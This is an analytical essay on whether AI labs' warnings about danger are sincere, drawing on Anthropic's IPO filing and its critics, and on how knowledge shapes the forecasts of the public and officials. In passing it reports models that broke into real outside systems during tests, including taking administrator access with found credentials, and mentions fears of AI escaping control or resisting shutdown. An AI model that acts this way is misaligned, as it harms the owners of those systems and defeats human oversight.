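US law lets buyers of newly issued shares sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or left out an important fact, even by honest mistake. The State of AI, a news site, argues that this makes the warning different from Anthropic's earlier ones. Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction, and doing so had helped it stand out as the careful lab, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement of what managers believe could go wrong.

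But the law gives companies much more reason to disclose risks than to omit them. Shareholders sue when an undisclosed danger hurts the share price, but not when a disclosed catastrophe fails to happen. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have omitted this risk. Semafor had wondered in September how they would word it, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

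Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk factors in the company's filing the wildest in the history of share offerings. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He observes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as routine.

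Both descriptions can be accurate. Most companies going public don't mention human extinction at all. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and "could" can mean one chance in a thousand as well as one in four. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, so he would probably find most corporate documents too mild.

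If he is right, this counts against the theory that Anthropic warns of danger to impress investors. A prospectus is a company's best opportunity to impress them, and Anthropic seems to have toned down its warnings there.

The prospectus is most useful for judging the pace of AI where Anthropic describes the present. Anthropic states that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. It also discloses that four of its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Investors could sue if these statements were false, and the statements can be checked against records, unlike a warning about extinction.

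### What spending reveals

Lab leaders often point to their spending as proof that they mean what they say. Mills puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, so a company would be unlikely to sign them unless it expected a great deal of business.

But a company can expect a lot of revenue without expecting AGI. Suppose the $750 billion falls due evenly over five years, or $150 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, which is about $67 billion a year. Anthropic would have to more than double its revenue to meet those payments, and grow further to cover its other costs. Agents that kept getting somewhat better at programming might bring in that much, even if AGI took until 2050.

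Much of the risk also falls on other people. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If demand disappoints, investors and suppliers would lose most of the money, though the founders' shares would also fall.

Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing it would need. So, at least in its spending plans, the company had expected too little demand, which is evidence against the view that it always exaggerates.

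### Reasons for doubt

Warning that an AI model might escape human control can help a company advertise, because the warning implies that the model is powerful. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, makes this argument in a discussion that 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports in Chinese. She doesn't think the warnings are necessarily a planned campaign, and accepts that many researchers and executives may really be worried. But she suspects that in the current market, investors may value a company more highly because its technology seems dangerous.

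Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the latest incidents didn't look like polished publicity. An OpenAI model under internal testing had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which suggests poor control more than impressive power. A third editor, Anthony Ha, correctly objected that Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no calculation behind it that anyone can check, though this is a complaint about the estimate's accuracy rather than Hubinger's honesty.

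Warnings might also lead to rules that hurt a lab's competitors. If every AI company had to spend $10 million a year on safety audits, Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its revenue, while a start-up with sales of $50 million would pay 20%. But lawmakers have often aimed such rules at the largest labs. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it.

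Anthropic's own proposals are harder to classify. Its draft AI bill leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger in some ways than a rival proposal and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Having fewer state laws to follow would benefit Anthropic, whatever the effect on its rivals.

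The most damaging charge against the labs is that they are rushing to build the technology they warn about. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

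The organisers also object that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it has lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

The signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone; Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible; and Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models lead to AGI. People with such different views can agree that a company's words don't match its actions, but their signatures aren't evidence of how fast AI is improving or how dangerous it is.

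The statement also doesn't accuse Anthropic of disbelieving its own warnings. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He is alleging self-deception, much like the bias that Babcock and Loewenstein found in their students.

A lab's leaders can sincerely fear self-improving AI and still race to build it. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if they build it first and 25% if a careless rival does. If they can't stop the rival, racing looks like the safer choice. But if every lab reasons this way, the rush might raise the risk to 30% whoever wins. Anthropic's version of the argument is that a careful company that succeeds commercially will push others to compete on safety, which it calls a "race to the top".

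The people who estimated the 20% and the 25% have a conflict of interest, because they will become rich if the answer is to race. Coxon, who had heard these arguments from the inside, told Mills that people were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

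All this gives more reason to doubt what labs say about danger than what they say about how fast AI is advancing. A company racing to build self-improving AI may fear it less than it claims, but it probably thinks such AI is close enough to be worth racing for.

### Investors, officials and the public

The labs have been fairly consistent in what they tell different audiences about the pace of AI progress, whereas a company that didn't believe its own claims might tell each audience whatever suited it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI self-improvement the core of the business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic has described the same process to the public in *When AI builds itself*, and its staff's survey answers also pointed to fast progress.

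Telling every audience the same thing is only modest evidence of sincerity, because promising fast progress helps the industry with all of them. Investors pay for growth, customers don't want to fall behind, and officials who believe AI will soon decide which country is strongest are more likely to help the labs get electricity and chips.

The labs' statements about danger vary more. Hubinger publicly gave a probability of more than 10%, while the prospectus for investors said only "could". Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, when OpenAI was far larger, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the risk, or about how well governments would handle it, but his new position also suited his company.

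What Anthropic tells officials has sometimes hurt its business. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Losing the government as a customer is evidence that Anthropic sincerely holds its views on how people should use AI, but not that it expects fast progress, because a company that expected slow progress might have refused as well.

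Former employees provide better evidence on pace. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, now helps to run a company that sets safety benchmarks, so he still has some interest in people being alarmed. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Coxon accused both of his former employers of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gave up his shares for that reason, so he probably did not think it was decades away.

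## Whether technical knowledge changes what people expect

Surveys find only weak and inconsistent links between what people know about AI and when they expect it to reach a given ability. It is therefore unclear whether AI developers expect faster progress than most outsiders because they know far more about the technology. If they do, teaching the public how AI works should narrow the gap, but hardly anyone has run an experiment to test this.

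### Why trained systems are hard to explain

When a payroll program pays an employee twice, an engineer can usually find the faulty line of code and explain to the employee what went wrong.

Engineers train a language model rather than writing it line by line. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and give it text with the next word hidden. The network assigns a probability to each possible word, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that the correct word would have received a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can write fluently. Developers then train it further on tasks such as programming, strengthening whatever led to a success.

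Nobody chose the value of any particular parameter, so if an agent deletes the wrong file, its developers can't point to a faulty line of code. Researchers can trace parts of a model's calculation, but no lab can fully explain why its model did what it did.

Comparing AI models to a clever child, an intern or a professor doesn't help much either, because a person's skills tend to go together. The models in Kelly and colleagues' test, however, were much better at long deductions than at counting.

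Even simple technical words can confuse survey respondents. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that she thinks of her retired aunt, who might well ask, "What's data? What do you mean by patterns?" Yam keeps such terms out of her survey questions, which makes the questions easier to answer but also makes it harder to ask the public about a precise milestone.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents could earn a reward by correctly choosing whether language models work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or through an intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% chose prediction, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. This suggests that many people have a definite but mistaken picture of the technology,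 although the brain answer has some basis, since the brain loosely inspired the artificial neural networks that models run on.

### Next-word predictor or digital person

The usual short explanation of a language model is that it predicts the next word. This is accurate but incomplete. It can remind people that a fluent sentence may be false, but it also makes agents sound like phone autocomplete, which can't do a day's programming work.

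Predicting text well can require much more than a memory for common phrases. A model can best predict what follows "347 × 29 =" in a text it has never seen if it can multiply. Later training on tasks rewards whatever methods work, and these may be unlike anything in the original text.

The explanation also leaves out the agent's tools and the loop it works in, which let it find and fix its mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to do a job and gets each step right 99% of the time. If it never notices a mistake, it will finish only 37% of such jobs without an error. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, it will finish about 90%. Someone who pictures a machine adding one word after another will expect the first result and be surprised by an agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the bug.

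The opposite explanation, "it thinks like a person", leads people to judge an agent as they would a colleague. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) tested this by paying participants for accurate predictions of which tasks an AI would get right. The participants relied heavily on how hard each task seemed for humans. This can lead people to expect too much or too little of an agent. A manager who sees it solve an olympiad problem may trust it to read a simple chart, while one who sees it misread the chart may conclude that it can't do mathematics.

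The comparison with people may also distort expectations of how fast agents will improve. A new employee who can be left alone for an hour might need years before she can be left alone for a week. At the recent growth rate estimated by METR, agents' time horizons would go from one hour to a 40-hour week in about two years, or in about three at the long-run rate. Nobody seems to have tested whether people base their forecasts of agents' progress on how fast people progress in their careers.

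Psychologists have tested how such descriptions affect beliefs about today's models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

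The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video, which explained how a model generates text, made no clear difference to these ratings. But in a follow-up with 604 people nine months later, it made participants less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. A short technical explanation can therefore make people more careful users. Neither experiment measured how fast participants thought AI would improve.

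### What AI literacy predicts

AI literacy means knowledge of how AI systems are made, what they can do and where they fail, though definitions vary. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes one influential list of 17 competencies, including the ability to identify AI's strengths and weaknesses. Researchers measure literacy with knowledge tests, projects or self-ratings. Self-ratings are the least reliable because someone who knows little may not realise how much there is to know.

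The best-known result in this field is that people who know less about AI tend to be more inclined to use it (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*). Most people expect the opposite. All 36 senior executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

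Seven studies found the reverse. In one, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then said how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments, on a scale from "not at all" (1) to handing in its work unchanged (5). Each extra correct answer went with a score 0.05 points lower, so a student who got 22 questions right would be half a point less willing than one who got 12. (About 42% of the students failed an attention check, but leaving them out did not change the significance of the result.)

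Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program could write a love poem is more likely to feel awe when it does, and that awe makes her want to use it more. But in their last study, which had 1,006 participants, people who knew more about AI were the keener ones to hand over tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

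Being receptive to AI is different from expecting it to advance quickly. A student may love having a chatbot write her poems and assume it will never do much else, while a programmer may refuse to use agents because she expects them to take her job within three years. The study's ratings of AI's capability are more relevant, and people with higher AI literacy gave higher ratings. Among 1,000 participants, each additional correct answer on a 17-question test was associated with a rating 0.07 points higher. This is consistent with the idea that people expect little of AI because they know little about it, but the ratings cover what people think AI can do, not how soon they expect it to do more.

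One of the seven studies does include a question about pace, and it found that people in countries with less AI expertise were more likely to expect rapid change. Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries, using an index of AI skills and jobs and an Ipsos survey from late 2021. They combined four statements into a measure of receptivity, including one that AI products would "profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years". Countries with twice the score on the skills index had about six percentage points less agreement on average, or a little under four after adjusting for health, education and income. The relationship also held for each statement separately. However, the survey predates ChatGPT, and differences between countries are weak evidence of differences between people within them.

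In Sweden, people's self-rated knowledge of AI was almost unrelated to when they expected AI developments to happen. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 took part. Respondents rated their own knowledge of AI and said whether each of six developments would ever happen and, if so, when. The correlation between knowledge and expected date was 0.02 for AI that performs all jobs as well as humans. For superintelligence beyond human control, people who thought they knew more tended to give later dates, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

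These correlations exclude everyone who answered "never", including the 72% of respondents who said AI would never do all jobs. Knowledge might persuade some people that a development will happen eventually without affecting the dates people give. The same data contain a hint of this. Fors Connolly and colleagues classed about 11% of the sample as sceptics, who mostly expected neither great benefits nor great harm from AI. People with high self-rated knowledge had 2.8 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than among the sceptics.

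Formal training doesn't show a clear effect either. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2018 survey of Americans, found that the forecasts of people with computer science or engineering degrees largely overlapped with everyone else's. These graduates also expected advanced AI sooner than AI researchers did at the time. If they had known as much as the researchers, they might well have predicted later dates.

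### Experiments with information

Researchers can test whether learning about AI changes people's forecasts by giving information about it to a randomly chosen group and then asking everyone the same questions. A correlation between knowledge and forecasts isn't enough, because people who already expect a lot from AI may read more about it.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of worker by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated. The dates they had read did not meaningfully change their estimates. Only the group that read "2060" became significantly more worried about losing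 work. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have sounded more believable.

This result suggests that announcing expert forecasts may do little to close the gap. But the experiment gave participants only a date, with no way to check it, and someone who believed the forecast could still expect her own employer to take decades to respond. The experiment also had only one wave, so it could not show whether the forecast changed participants' expectations later.

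More specific information has had more effect. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisors between November 2024 and April 2025, emailing invitations to more than 80,000 addresses. The advisors estimated what share of the core work in four tax occupations a computer could already do. The researchers then showed randomly chosen groups how their estimates compared with those of a government research institute. The institute's estimates were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors.

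The advisors' initial estimates were well below these figures. After seeing the figures, they raised their estimates, though less for advisors and auditors than for junior staff. They also expected higher revenue and profits. Their hiring plans and the number of vacancies they advertised did not change. An employer can evidently accept that machines could do more of the work and still see no reason to employ fewer people soon, as the slow-diffusion account would predict. However, the institute's figures describe what was already technically possible, so the experiment doesn't show how fast the advisors expected AI to improve.

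Information can also reduce people's concern. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that Americans and Germans worried less about automation after receiving scientific findings on its likely effects on the labour market. Informing the public might therefore raise or lower expectations, depending on which facts the informer picks.

### Experiments with demonstrations and use

Insiders often say that outsiders would change their minds if they saw what AI can do. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. People may change these policy opinions without changing how fast they expect AI to advance.

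*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 British adults of working age did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions on a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT. The median session lasted 28 minutes.

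Those who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it. They were no more likely to think that technology would replace them within five years. All participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them, so complete newcomers might have reacted more strongly. The researchers asked their questions right after the tasks and did not follow up. Reactions to half an hour with a 2023 chatbot are also weak evidence of how people would react to watching a 2026 agent work for an afternoon.

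Longer use doesn't reliably make people good judges of AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by METR in which experienced software developers predicted that AI tools would make them 24% faster. Afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually worked 19% more slowly. The tools date from early 2025 and current agents are far better, so the measured slowdown is out of date. It is still worrying that skilled people who used a tool on their own work got the direction of its effect wrong.

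Two recent studies followed users' expectations over time. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared what researchers expected of AI with what they thought after working with it. These researchers found AI more helpful and trustworthy than they had expected, but were disappointed by its speed and the effort involved. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), users rated AI's present and future influence on their working lives in three waves. Their expectations for the future stayed high, while the gap between their future and present ratings went from 1.3 points to 1.4 and then 0.9. Experience seems to have brought AI's present influence closer to what they expected, without raising their expectations much.

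No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether technical knowledge changes what people expect of AI. A good one might randomly assign 3,000 adults to an explanation of how models work, a recording of an agent doing a long task, an hour of using an agent themselves, METR's record of progress, or nothing. It would ask everyone LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks, repeat it three months later, and eventually check the answers against what agents could do. At least one trial in progress, *Anticipating AI*, may come close. It studies beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, and ran until the end of September 2026, but its registration hides the outcome measures until the study is complete. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology replacing or assisting workers, but they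 registered outcomes about jobs and incomes, not the pace of AI.

### The deficit model and its critics

Many of these experiments are based on an assumption that researchers who study public views of science call the deficit model. According to this model, the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, so more information should reduce the disagreement.

A classic case against it comes from Cumbria in northern England, where radioactive caesium fell on the hills after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The British government restricted sheep sales there, and officials said the restrictions would last about three weeks. Their scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay, but it stayed available to plants in the hills' acid, peaty soil, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that the scientists had also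 ignored what the farmers knew about the land and how sheep graze. The farmers' distrust came partly from watching the experts make these mistakes.

In *What Do You Think About AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites a University College London survey which found that AI researchers assume public distrust of AI comes from a lack of understanding. She disagrees. Her own survey of 3,513 British adults found that people had different views of different uses of AI, and that Black and Asian respondents were especially concerned about facial recognition in policing. People can object to being stopped by police because of a false match without knowing how the technology works.

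Other data support her. In the Pew survey, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the United States would regulate AI too little than too much. Anthropic found in late 2025 that 74% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. If distrust came mainly from ignorance, people who know the technology well should be much less distrustful. The daily users did trust AI companies more than other people did, but people who trust the companies are also more likely to become heavy users.

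This argument is strong when the question is whether AI is good or bad, but much weaker when it is how fast AI will improve. Being the victim of a false match doesn't help anyone predict when agents will complete eight-hour software tasks. But local knowledge does help people forecast what agents will change. A nurse who remembers how long her hospital took to replace its records system may be a better judge of when an agent will handle its admissions than the engineer who built the agent.

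### Experts who know the same things and disagree

People with similar technical training disagree about what to expect from AI, which suggests that knowledge alone doesn't determine expectations. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and Rodney Brooks said 2200. LEAP's experts also disagreed widely on how likely AI was to help solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

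Even experts' forecasts depend on how a question is worded. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, or when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years.

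Experts may disagree partly because they have met different ideas within their own field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts about "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Among those more familiar with the idea, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of the others. The causation could run either way, since experts who worry about AI have more reason to read such arguments. People can also expect fast progress whether or not they think future AI will have its own goals.

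The superforecasters' predictions are the hardest to explain by technical knowledge. Superforecasters need no special training in AI, yet their median date for eight-hour tasks was earlier than the experts' and much earlier than the public's. The experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament, so knowing the field may well have helped then. By 2026, however, METR had published several years of measurements that anyone could extrapolate without technical knowledge. For predicting how long a task agents will manage next year, an hour studying those measurements is probably more useful than an hour learning how a model is trained.

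## How officials form their view of AI

METR's measurements are public, so a senator's aide could study them as easily as a forecaster could, but it is hard to tell how many aides do. Pollsters have asked officials whether they like AI, understand it and want to regulate it, but have rarely asked how soon they expect it to gain particular abilities.

### What officials expect

The main exception is a survey in which officials expected faster progress than most experts do. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the government. The specialists' median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, while LEAP's median expert gave 2050 for AGI.

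Much of that 18-year difference may come from the definitions of AGI and the sample. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be on sale and to beat nine out of ten professionals at a limited cost, whereas the security survey's definition includes no such test. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, recruited people through its professional networks, and 93% of them had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who think AI is overrated are less likely to choose that work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the project.

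In their written answers, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another wrote that leaders overestimated what AI could do now and underestimated how hard it would be to fit language models into military equipment. These are specialists' opinions of their colleagues, who might have described themselves differently. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute has found security officials very difficult to reach in the past.

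Evidence on local government is older. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The surveys asked how AI would affect jobs, privacy and democracy by 2050, but not when it would gain particular abilities. Most officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. Those who thought such decisions unlikely may have expected slow progress, or may only have expected federal or state officials to decide instead.

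Nobody seems to have published a survey of when members of Congress expect AI to reach any milestone, but two writers have collected members' public statements. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger used Anthropic's Claude to look up every member's statements and an OpenAI model to score them. Roughly 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 others. The blogger calls the scores noisy, and some look generous. For example, one member made the list for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies.

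NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members by attitude in June 2026. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, but these attitudes are weak evidence of how fast either party expects AI to improve. Members also choose their public statements with voters and donors in mind. When the journalist told Democratic offices that she had classed their bosses as "critical", anxious press officers called to object.

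In Britain, YouGov surveyed just over 100 MPs in May 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Just 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate it (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*). The general election of July 2024 replaced about half of the House of Commons, so these figures partly describe people who are no longer MPs.

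The European evidence is even thinner. *Navigating the AI frontier* (2023) studied members of the European Parliament's special committee on AI, but its questions were about bias and regulation. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Germany's Center for Advanced Internet Studies, summarises a study of parliamentary documents by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer. They found that the parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after the release of ChatGPT. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* argues that Europe is not aware enough of progress at the frontier, but this is a judgment about European institutions and does not measure what officials believe.

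### Who briefs them

Committee hearings are the most visible way for legislators to learn about AI, but members use them to raise many concerns besides AI's progress. At a 2026 House roundtable with AI executives, academics and corporate users, members asked about fake pornographic images, models that might refuse to support lethal military action, and AI's energy use, according to an account on Rep. Min's website. These are reasonable questions, but members wouldn't learn from the answers how long a task agents will be able to complete next year.

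Companies fill much of the gap in officials' knowledge of AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta also lobby on many other issues. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional aides tell him that their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. His foundation trains such aides and helps run a programme that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Other fellowships place technologists in congressional offices, and some critics object to these fellowships' links with the industry.

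Campaigners brief officials too. The British group ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 to brief them one at a time about the risk of extinction. By May 2026 it reported 125 signatures on a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026). Westminster Brief's *AI safety* records that an MP opened a December 2025 debate by thanking two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping him prepare.

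Even a careful survey can reach officials in a distorted form. At the launch of the national security survey, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. In her report, their median estimate of the probability was 33%.

Officials can also learn about AI from government AI institutes, whose staff can test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits, which helps it compete with AI labs for researchers. In a December 2025 answer to the House of Lords, a minister said that there was considerable uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", without saying when either might arrive (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

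Officials also learn from using AI. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). Members of Congress and their staff use chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' mail and prepare questions for hearings (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These are mostly chatbot tasks, so an aide could use AI every day without ever seeing an agent work for an hour.

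Some of what Congress hears about AI is discouraging. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for members, tested AI for summarizing bills. Its director told a House panel in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). A member who heard that had good reason to distrust AI summaries but did not learn how quickly they were improving.

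### The office that Congress closed

Congress used to have its own technology advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Over 23 years, the office produced some 750 reports under a board of 12 legislators, six from each party.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could be blunt about hype. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote a paper for it on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He concluded that a near-perfect defense was so unlikely that policy should not be based on it. His conclusion angered the plan's supporters.

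Newt Gingrich's Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together spent more than that on lobbying in 2025.

In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to revive the office, but Congress never enacted the funding. That year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a technology assessment team that has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls the team "better than nothing". Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and that office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release.

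Congress has also lost expertise elsewhere. Noveck (2025) testified that committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at the main support agencies has fallen by 45% since the mid-1970s. The Brennan Center cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with their access.

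A new Office of Technology Assessment would make Congress less dependent on companies, but its forecasts wouldn't necessarily be accurate. An office that relied on the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament would have told members that AI had less than a one in ten chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Long studies would also go out of date, because agents' time horizons would grow about sixfold during an 18-month study if METR's long-run trend held.

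### Reasons to wait

Officials can expect fast progress in AI and still do little about it. In the security survey, 59% of respondents named slow response as one of the biggest gaps in American defences against AI threats, and several said the government had no process for deciding how to act on a warning sign.

Making a law takes a long time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Over that period, time horizons grew more than fiftyfold on METR's long-run trend. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered.

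Few senior congressional staff expect Congress to regulate AI soon. In April 2026, only 11% thought it was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). An earlier edition, from around spring 2024, found that 13% expected AI regulation that year. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86% of responding aides wanted the government to regulate AI, so lack of support doesn't explain these low expectations. But an aide who expects a bill to fail has little reason to spend much time learning what should be in it.

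AI also competes for officials' attention with problems that are already hurting voters. While members attended that House roundtable, colleagues elsewhere were debating government surveillance, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives also face election every two years, so one who expects AGI in 2032 has to win at least two more elections to still be in office by then.

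Expecting fast progress can even be a reason to oppose new rules. Many Republicans told NOTUS that the United States had to stay ahead of China, which seems more urgent if advanced AI is close.

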